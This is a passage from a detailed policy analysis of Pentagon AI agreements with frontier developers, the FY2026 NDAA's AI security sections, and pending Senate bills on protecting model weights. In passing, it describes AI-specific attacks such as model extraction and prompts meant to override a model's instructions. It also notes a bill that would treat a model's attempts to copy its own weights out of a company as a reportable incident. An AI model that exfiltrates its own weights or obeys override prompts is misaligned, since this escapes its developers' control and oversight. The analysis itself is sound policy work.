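The small initial sum weakens the ordinary financial penalties. If DoD had paid a developer only $2 million, triple damages under the False Claims Act would be at most about $6 million, compared with $600 million if DoD had paid the full ceiling. The OpenAI and Anthropic agreements are also for a fixed amount, so DoD pays an agreed sum instead of reimbursing costs. The developer pays for any extra security itself unless the parties included it in the price.

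The developers probably cared more about the production agreements that could follow than about the prototypes. Federal law lets DoD award a production agreement without a new competition if it held a competition for the prototype and the developer completed the prototype successfully. A developer that hopes for years of military business may accept security terms that a $2 million prototype alone would not justify.

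Reports conflict on whether the agreements ran for one year or two. Breaking Defense gave July 2026 as the estimated completion date for OpenAI's project, while The Decoder described two years of work for all four companies. The difference is largely explained by an extension listed on HigherGov, in which DoD moved the end date of OpenAI's one-year agreement from June 15, 2026, to June 15, 2027. Anthropic's agreement had a two-year term from the start, according to the company's announcement, which appears in Defence Leaders' *Pentagon Taps Anthropic To Develop AI Under $200M Agreement*.

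OpenAI was still under contract after July 2026. In September, a DoD spokesman referred to the department's "active" contracts with the company, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. If The Decoder is right about the two-year term, the Google and xAI agreements run until July 2027. Anthropic's would too, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth banned government use of the company's services in March 2026, and a federal judge overturned his decision in August. It is unclear whether DoD ended Anthropic's prototype agreement in the meantime.

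### What the developers had to deliver

For more than a year, DoD published little about the agreements beyond their purpose and price. In July 2026, the Office of Senator Warren complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that DoD was expanding AI on classified systems while giving "virtually no details regarding contractual specifics." The Intercept, a news organization, then obtained more than 400 pages of documents through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which has posted them on its website. They include the original agreements with all four companies and some later amendments, many of them heavily redacted.

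According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the developers agreed to:

- build prototypes for uses such as logistics, intelligence and "warfighting," and give DoD access to their best language models
- refine their models repeatedly for problems in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems
- advise DoD on its AI strategy and brief it on model performance, case studies and likely trends
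- give presentations at technical meetings, with Google also leading seminars on "responsible AI" and briefing DoD on how adversaries use AI
- send engineers and policy experts to tabletop exercises, in which participants work through a simulated situation
- forecast the risks that their future models might create

DoD could also give the developers datasets for testing models on military tasks, briefings on its missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. Some of this information was very likely CUI, which a developer could keep in an enclave. The agreements provided for briefings in both classified and unclassified settings.

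The promise to refine models could affect a developer's own security more, but only if the developer tuned them on DoD's data in its main training cluster. The passages that The Intercept quotes give the purpose of the refinement but not its location.

The risk forecasts were meant to help DoD "avoid strategic surprise." The rationale in the agreements is that developers see the next generation of models before anyone else. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that developers' forecasts have so far offered little evidence and tend to stress risks that suit the companies. She wants independent assessors to do the forecasting.

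DoD can't judge how well a model needs to be guarded without some idea of what it will be able to do, and the developer has the earliest information. But the developer may understate dangerous capabilities in its forecasts to avoid expensive security requirements, or exaggerate them to attract investors and customers. DoD could use the forecasts as early warnings and have its own experts test the finished models before deciding how much protection they need.

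Later versions of the agreements added deliverables. DoD redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, so the list above is incomplete.

### What the documents reveal about security

The Intercept's two articles on the documents describe no clause on the security of the developers' own computers, controlled unclassified information, incident reports, foreign access, data rights or the protection of weights. The agreements may still contain such clauses, because the articles concern the military's use of AI and aren't presented as complete lists of terms. Security terms are also among the most likely to be redacted, since a company can plausibly argue that details of its defenses are confidential.

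A calculation with invented numbers shows how weak this evidence is. Suppose that before the release, an observer thought it 50 percent likely that an agreement contained a clause protecting the original weights. Suppose also that if there was such a clause, there was an 80 percent chance that redactions or selective reporting would hide it. After reading the coverage and finding no clause, the observer should lower the estimate only to:

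(0.50 × 0.80) ÷ (0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50) = 44 percent

The table separates what is public from what DoD redacted and what the public accounts leave open. It includes terms that OpenAI published itself.

| Subject | What is public | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of the developer's systems | No clause reported | Whether NIST SP 800-171 or a stricter standard applies |
| CUI | DoD may share datasets, briefings and plans | Where and how the developer must store them |
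| Incident reporting | No clause reported | Whether the developer must report a theft of weights |
| Personnel | OpenAI will send cleared engineers to help the military | Whether staff who train the models need any screening |
| Foreign access | No clause reported | Whether the terms restrict foreign employees or investors |
| Data rights | No clause reported | Who controls a model tuned for DoD |
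| Model weights | OpenAI says its classified deployment is cloud-only | Whether OpenAI must protect its other copies |
| "System Oversight" | The title of a section in OpenAI's February 2026 amendment | The section's text, which DoD redacted in full |
| Later deliverables | DoD added some | Their descriptions, which DoD redacted |

A DoD regulation, 32 CFR part 236, directs the department to include a duty to report cyber incidents in every kind of agreement, including other transaction agreements, if covered defense information will be on the company's systems. The four agreements should therefore include this duty if DoD shared such information for the developers to keep on their own systems. Like the DFARS clause, the duty concerns only the systems that hold DoD's information.

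Federal law also requires many prototype agreements with more than $5 million in payments to let GAO examine the participants' records. An auditor could use this right to look into spending or performance, but it is much narrower than a right to test a developer's servers.

The law provides less of a default on data rights. The usual procurement rules on rights in technical data do not automatically apply to other transaction agreements, so those rights depend on what the parties negotiated. They affect security because a tuned model may reveal what DoD uses it for. If the developer keeps a copy after the work ends, that copy needs protection, and only the agreement can require the developer to protect or delete it.

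### The move to classified networks

In early 2026, DoD tried to extend the prototype agreements to classified networks. Anthropic refused to sign without contractual bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. DoD then reached follow-up agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI. OpenAI reportedly completed its agreement on February 27, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "definitely rushed." When DoD announced agreements with eight companies for classified networks in May, OpenAI said its part was the deal it had already announced, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026).

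The rush raises security concerns because such an agreement includes few terms automatically and the public dispute with Anthropic had focused attention on surveillance and weapons. Negotiators could have reused security terms from the 2025 agreements, but those terms would have been written for prototypes.

OpenAI's amended agreement of February 27, which The Intercept obtained, provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military and help government employees install and use the system. The engineers may serve in "warfighting support settings," including the regional and functional commands that run military operations.

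OpenAI says its embedded engineers hold clearances, but they will learn how the military uses the model, which makes them attractive targets for foreign intelligence services. OpenAI should limit their access to its commercial systems, because a spy who recruited one of them could otherwise get both military information and a way to reach the original weights. The public terms do not mention such a limit.

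DoD redacted the whole "System Oversight" section. The title could refer to people supervising the model's decisions, to OpenAI monitoring how DoD uses it, or to DoD checking OpenAI's work. The second reading best fits OpenAI's public statements that it will check whether DoD respects the agreed limits, but this is a guess.

None of the released Google and xAI documents contains such an oversight section. When The Intercept published its article in September, the government had not released the other companies' equivalent agreements for classified networks. Google's and xAI's may include one, so its absence from the released documents doesn't show that DoD gave OpenAI special treatment.

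### The disputed "minimal refusal rates" draft

A released version of amendment P00003 to OpenAI's agreement lists the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among the deliverables. It defines these as models designed for national security uses that have "minimal refusal rates." A separate document that OpenAI and the government signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to the amendment's contents.

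OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans told The Intercept that DoD had proposed this wording in an earlier draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the final agreement does not include it.

The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. The government's account of the document changed several times. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later, the lawyer said that it was not the final version and that the government would provide the correct one, but gave no date. A DoD spokesman said that the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

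Both sides' accounts imply that DoD asked for such a model, and they differ from the released documents on whether OpenAI agreed. The February 6 signature doesn't prove that OpenAI agreed, since the parties may have signed a different text with the same number. The DoD spokesman's statement doesn't prove the opposite, because it would be true even if the February 27 version had replaced an earlier amendment that contained the phrase. The February 27 version has the same heading for mission models, but DoD redacted all the text under it. The correct version of P00003 would probably settle the matter, but the government had not released it when The Intercept published its article.

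The dispute is mainly about use, but it also affects security. A version of the model with fewer refusals would be a separate set of weights to protect. A thief who stole an ordinary model might have to retrain it to remove its refusals, and stealing this version would save him that work. DoD and OpenAI would therefore have reason to guard this version at least as well as the commercial one, including wherever OpenAI built and tested it.

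If the government supplied a draft by mistake once, other documents in the release may also be drafts, and their clauses may not be in force.

### "All lawful purposes"

When OpenAI announced its first DoD agreement in June 2025, it said that every use had to be consistent with its usage policies. The company could therefore object to a legal use that its policies banned.

DoD changed its position in January 2026. According to Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), its new AI strategy opposed any restrictions on use beyond those in law, and DoD planned to add contract language permitting "any lawful use." OpenAI's February agreement contains a version of this language. The clause, which OpenAI published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), allows DoD to use the system "for all lawful purposes," consistent with operational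 requirements and established safety procedures.

The clause also bars DoD from letting the system independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or DoD policy requires human control. DoD may not use the system for unconstrained monitoring of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" the surveillance laws the clause lists. OpenAI describes its limits more simply as three "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions.

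Critics argue that the contract language is weaker than OpenAI's summary. Tech Policy Press's *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* points out that some domestic surveillance may be legal in the government's view, in which case a promise to obey the law would not prevent it. The Intercept likewise concludes that the agreement permits any use the government considers legal.

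OpenAI responded to part of this criticism on March 2 by publishing additional contract language. The new language bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that DoD buys from companies. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies within DoD, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services. These terms are noticeably stricter, but they still apply only to "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, which leaves room for argument about whether they cover information on Americans that DoD collects while targeting foreigners.

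OpenAI also says that the contract applies the relevant laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes could not loosen the limits. The published excerpt supports this only in part. It cites DoD's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, January 25, 2023, which plausibly refers to that version. But it cites the surveillance statutes by their ordinary names, which would normally include later amendments. Other parts of the contract may clarify OpenAI's position.

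### Limits on use and duties to secure

Almost all the published terms of OpenAI's classified agreement limit what DoD may do with the model or help OpenAI enforce those limits. Some of these terms improve the security of the model's weights as a side effect.

| Published term | Main purpose | Effect on the security of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on weapons and surveillance | Limit DoD's use | None |
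| Cloud-only deployment | Keep the model off weapons and other devices in the field | Fewer copies outside guarded data centers |
| OpenAI's control of the safety stack, the software that enforces its limits | Let OpenAI detect or block banned uses | Little, and updates need a secure route into the classified network |
| Cleared OpenAI staff | Support DoD and watch for misuse | Background checks for people working on the deployment |
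| OpenAI's right to terminate | Deter DoD from breaking the terms | None |

The cloud-only deployment term has the clearest security benefit. If DoD put a model on a drone or a field computer, an enemy who captured the device might be able to extract the weights. In a classified cloud region, the same weights are on guarded servers that DoD has authorized. OpenAI's stated reason for the term is that fully autonomous weapons would need the model on the device. The term restricts only where DoD's copies may be, not the copies OpenAI keeps for research and commercial use.

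OpenAI's control of its safeguards creates a security risk for DoD. The company says it will run and update classifiers, programs that look for prohibited uses, so new files will have to enter the classified network repeatedly. An attacker who compromised OpenAI's development systems could try to hide malicious code in an update. Accreditation rules provide for scans and checks at the network's border, but neither reliably catches harmful code that OpenAI has unknowingly approved. DoD would be safer if it could also inspect how OpenAI builds and tests its updates, but OpenAI does not mention such a right in its post.

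The only inspections OpenAI's post describes are of DoD. OpenAI's staff and software are supposed to "independently verify" that the military respects the red lines, and OpenAI can terminate the agreement if DoD breaks the terms. A security requirement would instead apply to OpenAI. For example, DoD might require OpenAI to report any theft of the weights from which the classified model derives, let government assessors test the systems that store them, and accept a reduced payment if it failed. The post includes no such requirements, but it presents only selected language from the agreement and was written to answer criticism about surveillance and weapons.

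Most of the public debate has also been about how AI is used. Senator Warren's letter asked about safeguards against misuse. Newsmax reported, citing a person familiar with one company's agreement, that it called for respect for constitutional rights and for human oversight of missions in which AI acts with some autonomy. Neither the letter nor the reported terms concerned how the companies protect their models from theft.

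DoD's campaign for "any lawful use" shows that it can seek the same contract term from several frontier developers at once. It announced the policy in January 2026, and OpenAI's agreement included a version of it by the end of February. Developers can permit wider use by signing an agreement, but a demand to protect research copies of the weights would be harder to meet quickly because it could require new buildings and slow research. Still, DoD could have asked for a dated security plan with outside inspections in the same negotiations, and it would have another chance to do so if it extended the agreements beyond 2027.

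## The 2025 law on AI security for defense contractors, and bills to extend it

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual defense policy law, orders DoD to write security requirements for the AI it buys and to make its suppliers follow them. President Trump signed the law on December 18, 2025, five months after DoD announced its AI prototype agreements. The DFARS clauses, FedRAMP and the rules for classified networks are designed around protecting the government's own information, but section 1513 expressly covers model weights. It bases the level of protection on the harm that a model's theft would cause.

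Section 1513 is legislation, so a contract rule based on it would not be evidence that the government can set security requirements through purchasing without a new law. But Congress let DoD decide nearly all the content of the requirements, which could be strict or weak, or take years to write. The main question is therefore what DoD can do now under existing law.

### What section 1513 requires

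*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, requires DoD to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires. DoD must then amend the DFARS, "or take other similar action," to require contractors to follow the framework's best practices.

The framework has to address insider threats, counterfeit parts, poisoned training data, tampering, and the theft or accidental exposure of AI systems. It also has to cover continuous monitoring and incident reporting. RAND's security levels have a narrower scope and leave out tampering.

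Under section 1513, security must be proportional to the national security or foreign policy risk of someone stealing the AI system or tampering with it. A general-purpose model that has never been exposed to government data could therefore need the strongest protection, because a foreign state could do a lot of damage with a copy. CMMC, by contrast, requires strong protection only where a developer holds sensitive government information.

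DoD must give priority to the most capable AI systems, those likely to interest attackers most. The strictest security tier for these systems must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems." DoD has wide discretion in applying this standard, because national security systems range from unclassified military systems at IL5 to Top Secret networks. It could accept dedicated cloud servers run by US persons, or require an isolated network and cleared staff. The stricter reading fits the requirement's purpose better, since Congress placed it under the heading "Addressing extreme security risks" and meant it to counter "highly capable cyber threat actors."

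DoD must, as far as feasible, draw on existing NIST documents and build the framework as an extension of programs such as CMMC. Reusing CMMC would save time, but developers would assess themselves for as long as DoD's suspension of outside assessments lasts. Section 1513 does not solve this problem, because it names no assessor for contractors and sets no penalty for those that fall short.

A developer's lawyers could argue from the text that the framework mainly protects the copy of a model that DoD uses. The opening sentence gives the framework's purpose as reducing risks to DoD from using AI, and the list of threats concerns AI systems "of the Department of Defense" and DoD's own workforce. But the act also requires DoD to impose security requirements on contractors, and its definitions cover the development of a model as well as its use. A framework limited to DoD's own installations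 would also largely repeat section 1512, the provision just before it.

### The technology and the companies covered

"Covered artificial intelligence and machine learning technology" means an AI system that DoD acquires and "all associated components" involved in developing and deploying it. The act gives five examples:

- source code
- the numerical parameters of the trained system, including model weights
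- details of the methods and algorithms used to develop it
- the data used to develop it
- software used to evaluate whether it is trustworthy

None of DoD's standard cybersecurity clauses has a definition like this. Weights count as covered technology whether or not they contain CUI, so there is no need to argue over when a tuned model becomes controlled information. The list also includes training methods, and a rule that effectively protected them would have to cover laptops, internal chat and departing employees. How much of an ordinary commercial model's development counts as a component of the system DoD acquired is open to dispute.

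A "covered entity" is one that has "a contract or other agreement" with DoD under which it develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered technology. "Other agreement" includes the other transaction agreements through which DoD bought its 2025 prototypes. The DFARS does not govern those agreements, so amending it would not be enough to reach them. The phrase "other similar action" lets DoD cover them too, for instance by instructing agreements officers to put the same terms into every AI prototype agreement.

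The definition still depends on an agreement with DoD. If a cloud provider hosts a model for the military and the developer has no agreement with DoD, the rule would cover the cloud provider but would reach the developer only through a flow-down clause. The rule also would not reach a developer that DoD refuses to buy from. DoD left Anthropic out of its May 2026 agreements, and *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) described the two sides as still in dispute in October.

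### Tailoring, costs and the price of delay

Congress attached several conditions that a developer could use to argue for lighter requirements. The rules must fit the task a company performs and, where practicable, be "narrowly tailored" to the technology it handles. For example, a cloud provider that only stores encrypted weights should not face the same rules as the developer that trained the model.

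Tailoring often makes sense. If a contractor adapts an open-weight model to schedule truck repairs, protecting the original weights from theft is pointless because anyone can download them. Tampering would still matter, since a model with altered weights could give mechanics bad advice. The condition limits rules that do not fit the risk, so a narrowly tailored rule for a secret frontier model could still be very demanding because the risk is high.

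DoD must also consider costs and benefits, both to itself and to the "national security and technological leadership of the United States." It has to weigh slower AI development and deployment against the reduction in security risk. This tradeoff will probably be the main dispute over the strictest tier, because RAND's suggestions for SL4 and SL5 include measures that would slow research.

Some invented numbers show where that argument would turn. Suppose isolating a developer's weights would delay its next model by two months, at a cost to the country of $100 million, and would lower the chance of theft that year from 20 to 10 percent. Isolation is then worth the delay if a theft would do more than this much harm:

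$100 million ÷ 0.10 = $1 billion

Nobody has a reliable estimate of that harm. Training costs are a poor guide because they measure what the thief saves, while most of the damage would come from what a hostile state did with the model. Officials can therefore assume a low figure to avoid a strict rule or a high one to justify it. The act directs DoD, as far as feasible, to design the requirements so that it can compare such trade-offs "in a transparent manner." If DoD published its assumptions, outsiders could at least challenge them.

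None of these conditions lets DoD skip the rule altogether, because under the act the Secretary "shall" amend the DFARS or take similar action. But DoD could comply by issuing a modest rule and defending it as the result of the required weighing.

### A contract rule without a deadline

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rule. DoD must include timelines and milestones in the framework, but it chooses them. The only fixed deadline is for a progress update to the congressional defense committees within 180 days, which Crowell & Moring calculates as June 16, 2026.

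It is unclear whether DoD delivered the update, how far along the framework is, or whether DoD has drafted a contract rule. The act requires DoD to send the update to Congress but not to publish it, so DoD could have delivered it without the public knowing. DoD must also consult industry and academia on the framework, and the companies it consults may know more than outsiders.

Statements by two senators suggest that no such rule was in force by October 2026. Jim Banks (Republican) and Kirsten Gillibrand (Democrat) sit on the Senate Armed Services Committee, one of the committees due to receive the update. On October 7, Banks wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth and the White House budget director about spies and other malicious insiders at frontier developers. According to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*, he asked DoD to find out about the developers' counterintelligence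 measures, the assets they considered most sensitive and their controls on employee access. A contract rule in force under section 1513 would already have given DoD much of that information. Gillibrand told DefenseScoop the same week that DoD was moving toward deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place."

CMMC's history suggests that the AI rule could be slow to arrive. Crowell & Moring point out that CMMC began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 defense act and took years to finalize. That act became law in December 2019, and CMMC requirements first appeared in contracts in November 2025. If the AI rule took as long, developers would first see it in late 2031. The AI rule should be quicker to write, because it could start with a handful of companies, whereas CMMC had to suit about 200,000. But Congress strongly supported CMMC too, and DoD still suspended part of it.

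ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for section 1513, argues that the requirements will encourage vendors to design for security from the start. Vendors will do so only if they expect a rule soon enough to influence what they build. A company planning a data center in 2026 has little reason to pay for protections that DoD has not specified and may not require for years.

### Section 1512 and DoD's own AI systems

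Section 1512 of the same act also sets a 180-day limit, but it is about how DoD protects the AI it uses. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (AGORA, 2025) requires a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI systems and of models used in national defense. It does not order DoD to put anything into contracts.

The policy must address several attacks specific to AI. In a serialization attack, someone hides malicious code in a model's file, and the code runs when a user loads the file. In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many questions and uses the answers to build an imitation. The policy must also cover tampering, data leaks, supply-chain attacks, and prompts designed to make a model ignore its instructions or restrictions.

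This policy would affect developers mostly through accreditation. For example, if DoD required its staff to scan every model file before loading it, a developer might have to deliver its weights in a format that makes hidden code harder to include. The developer would have no new duty to protect the original weights in its research cluster.

Section 1512 also required DoD to review its AI security practices and report to the House and Senate armed services committees by August 31, 2026. Three weeks before the deadline, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the report as still due, and it is unclear whether DoD has since submitted it. The report would also be useful for section 1513, because in it DoD must identify any further legal powers or resources it needs for its AI security policy. If DoD said it needed none, it would have trouble blaming later delays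 on a lack of authority.

### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

Banks and Gillibrand introduced a bill on September 29, 2026, that would make DoD's largest AI suppliers disclose how they protect their models. DefenseScoop brought it wider attention on October 8. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) reports that the Senate referred the bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, to the Armed Services Committee.

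The bill would cover companies that have, or are seeking, DoD contracts for AI worth at least $100 million in total. They must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous three years, or use a model from a company that did. Whether a company meets the $100 million threshold could depend on whether DoD counts contract ceilings or only committed money. Each of the four 2025 prototype agreements has a ceiling of $200 million, but DoD initially committed only about $2 million to OpenAI.

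DoD would have 180 days from enactment to issue regulations requiring these companies to disclose who has access to their model weights and training. The companies would also have to describe how they vet staff, control access, secure their supply chains and prevent theft or tampering. They would submit this information with any bid and certify at least every 90 days that it was still accurate and complete.

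According to Vincent, the bill would give a company 72 hours after discovery to report a national security incident such as the theft of model weights. The company would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior by a model, starting when it discovers that the issue is material. DoD would in turn have seven days to inform the armed services committees of an acute national security risk.

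However, the bill's security guidance is voluntary, so a company would not have to make its weights harder to steal. A developer could comply fully by reporting that 3,000 employees can copy its best model and certifying the same number every 90 days.

Disclosure could still lead to better protection. A DoD official who learned that 3,000 people could copy a model might refuse to sign the next agreement until the number fell. The company would also have to certify its protections several times a year, including those on research servers. These certifications would give employees more grounds to sue under the False Claims Act if a description was false and material to payment.

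The reporting duty would cover thefts from a separate research cluster, which clause 252.204-7012 does not, provided the developer notices them. It would work less well when an integrator holds the DoD contract and uses another company's model, because the integrator may not know who has access to the original weights. The regulations would have to state which company is responsible for those weights.

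### Gillibrand's earlier bill

The reporting system grew out of a broader bill that Gillibrand introduced on June 2, 2026. Section 5 of the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would require DoD to include a reporting clause in new AI contracts starting 30 days after enactment and add it to existing contracts within 90 days. Its definition of a contract includes any "other agreement," so the requirement would cover prototype agreements.

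The clause is unusually broad. The contractor would have to report incidents involving any AI model that it "developed, trained, fine-tuned, hosted, or provided." The wording does not limit the duty to the copy that DoD uses, so the theft of a research copy would count. Attempted thefts would also count if the evidence is credible, as would a model's attempts to copy its own weights out of the company. The June bill has no $100 million threshold and would apply to developers and providers of models that the Secretary designates as frontier models.

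DoD would have to pass each report to the National Security Agency's AI security center and to US Cyber Command, among others. This would help other developers if those agencies warned them about the same attackers. The bill would protect trade secrets in the reports, which should make companies more willing to include useful technical detail.

Most of the June bill concerns how DoD uses AI. It would ban AI from selecting nuclear targets, restrict surveillance of people in the United States and limit autonomous weapons. It would have been hard to win support for those restrictions while DoD was demanding the right to "any lawful use." The September bill appears to leave them out, and it has a Republican sponsor.

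| Measure | Companies covered | Duty to secure weights | Duty to report their theft | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1513 | Those that develop, deploy, store or host AI under a DoD agreement | Yes, once DoD writes the rule | Depends on the framework, which must cover incident reporting | Law since December 2025 |
| Gillibrand bill, S. 4656 | Developers and providers of frontier models that DoD designates | No | Within 72 hours | Referred to committee in June 2026 |
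| Banks-Gillibrand bill, S. 5601 | AI suppliers that meet the $100 million and $1 billion tests | No, guidance is voluntary | Within 72 hours | Referred to committee after its introduction in September 2026 |
| Jackson amendment to the House defense bill | Those that build, maintain or run AI for DoD and have access to sensitive AI information | No, guidance is voluntary | No | Offered in June 2026, outcome unclear |

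### The fiscal 2027 defense act

Congress often passes smaller defense proposals by adding them to the annual authorization act, so if these bills pass, it will most likely be as part of the fiscal 2027 act. The House passed its version 219 to 206 on July 22, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. An attempt to begin debate in the Senate had failed eight days earlier. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that the leaders of the two armed services committees were working on a negotiated version in late November.

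Negotiations were still under way in early December. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reports that party leaders were considering combining the act with a government funding bill. Temporary funding runs out on December 11, so they have little time to add disputed provisions.

The House bill would set up a program to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across DoD, from development and procurement to operation. Whether a theft from a developer's commercial systems would qualify depends on how the final text defines an incident. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes another provision to speed up the security authorization and deployment of AI models. The Senate committee's version would standardize the risk management framework across the military services,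 according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. These changes mostly concern how DoD approves and runs AI, and would not require changes to a developer's research cluster.

Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas offered an amendment on insider threats at AI contractors. The text, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would have DoD recommend measures such as staff vetting, access controls and monitoring for training infrastructure as well as models. It expressly makes these measures voluntary. Good recommendations would help a developer that already wants to improve its security, but a company that prefers to save the money could ignore them.

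Section 803 of the House bill could weaken section 1513. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) lists it as limiting the procurement clauses that DoD may apply to commercial products, and DoD buys much of its AI as a commercial product. Unless the final act makes an exception, one law could require DoD to impose AI security terms and another could forbid it to include them in commercial purchases.

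If the two Senate bills don't pass by the end of this Congress in early January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. That could help Gillibrand, but the new majority has many other AI proposals to consider.

Some of those proposals would not rely on government purchasing. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would require developers to let the National Security Agency review powerful models before release. It would apply whether or not a developer sells to the government. The reviews would examine what a model can do, such as helping with cyberattacks, but the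 article mentions no requirement to protect the model's weights.

### What DoD can do without another act

DoD already has the authority to do most of what the Banks-Gillibrand bill would require, if the developer agrees to the terms. It could ask a frontier developer for a list of the roles with access to its model weights, a certification every 90 days and a report of any theft within 72 hours. The parties can write these terms into an other transaction agreement. The bill would matter mainly because DoD would have to ask for these terms, and a developer couldn't avoid them by negotiating better than its rivals.

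Section 1513 supports going further than the bill and making protection of the weights mandatory. DoD could write the strictest tier first, for the few developers whose models would be most dangerous in the wrong hands, and the rest of the framework later. The act's instruction to prioritize the most capable systems favors that order.

DoD would not have to wait for a full DFARS rulemaking. It has used class deviations to change its cybersecurity clauses, and a class deviation could plausibly count as "other similar action." GSA used the same method for its AI clause, which took effect about seven months after the first draft. A DoD clause on weights would be harder to write than GSA's because it would need technical requirements and a way to check compliance, but GSA's experience suggests it would take months, or a year or two, rather than six years.

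The administration's preferences are probably a bigger obstacle than the law. According to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their models before release and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Six weeks later, DoD suspended CMMC's outside assessments. Security terms in a contract fit the order's wording because they are not a license, since a developer can turn down the contract. But officials who see compliance costs as the main problem may still use the cost-benefit clause in section 1513 to keep the requirements light.

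## Which parts of commercial model development a contract term reaches

A clause requiring a developer to "protect the weights of the model supplied" often wouldn't cover the developer's main store of weights, although it sounds as if it would. "The model supplied" could mean one file, a service or every copy of a model, and the most natural meaning depends on how the government buys the model.

### The same clause in five purchases

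The table gives the most likely reading of the clause in five common purchases. These readings are based on ordinary contract language rather than settled law, and a developer's lawyers could contest some of them.

| Purchase | Original or base weights | Training cluster | Algorithms | Successor models | Wording that would extend the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights as commercial customers | Disputed: every copy, or only the government's | Only while it holds the finished weights | No | Not until the government uses them | "Every copy, wherever stored" |
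| Version tuned from a commercial base model | Only the copy that runs the tuned version | Only if the developer does the tuning there | No | Same | "And any model from which it derives" |
| Remote access only | Doubtful, since the agency receives only answers | No | No | Same | "Any model used to perform the service" |
| Purchase through a cloud provider or prime contractor | Only the intermediary's copy | No | No | Same | A flow-down term that the developer accepts |
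| Open-weight model | Nothing left to keep secret | No | No | No, even if the next model is secret | A duty to prevent tampering, and a separate duty for unreleased models |

DoD can best argue that a security term covers the developer's other copies of a model when DoD uses the same weights as commercial customers. Identical copies are worth the same to a thief, so guarding only one, such as the copy on a classified network, achieves little. The developer could answer that it supplied DoD with one copy and set its price accordingly. Writing "every copy, wherever stored" into the contract would settle the argument in DoD's favor.

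That phrase still leaves unclear what counts as a copy. Before serving a model, developers often compress it by rounding each weight to fewer digits, so the served file may not contain the same numbers as the original. They also save unfinished versions, called checkpoints, during training, and a late checkpoint may be nearly as good as the finished model. The clause should mention both compressed versions and checkpoints.

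A tuned model is harder. If the developer tunes the base model with an adapter, it typically adds the product of two small matrices, B and A, to a large matrix of the original weights, W:

tuned weights = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they contain 131,072 numbers in total, or 0.8 percent as many. A clause limited to the tuned model protects W on the servers that run that model, because they need W as well as A and B. The copy of W in the developer's main store is arguably a different model, so the clause may not protect it, even though a thief who took it would get almost everything of value. Adding "any model from which it derives" to the clause would cover that copy.

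The clause should also define "derives," because developers often train a small model to imitate a larger one (distillation). An agency might buy the small model because it is cheap to run, while the larger one stays in the research cluster. The two share no weights, so the developer could deny that the small model derives from the larger one.

When an agency uses a model remotely, the developer could argue that it supplied no model. The developer may also send easy and hard questions to different models, and replace any of them without the agency noticing. A clause that applies to "any model used to perform the service" would cover all of these models. It would still need to say "every copy" to cover copies on servers that don't handle the agency's requests.

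An open-weight model needs protection only from tampering, so a contractor might have to show that its copy matches the published one. If the developer publishes one model and keeps a stronger one secret, buying the published model gives the government no contractual right to decide how the developer protects the stronger one.

The clause doesn't cover training methods in any of these purchases, because they are a separate asset that DoD would have to list. It also doesn't cover a successor model until the government starts using it. If a developer finishes a model in January and DoD adopts it in July, the model goes six months without the clause's protection, including the period before release when a stolen copy would give a rival the biggest lead. DoD could instead cover every later model that the developer trains with at least as much computing power as the one supplied. The clause would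 then cover the training cluster from the start of the next such run.

### What DoD has "acquired" under section 1513

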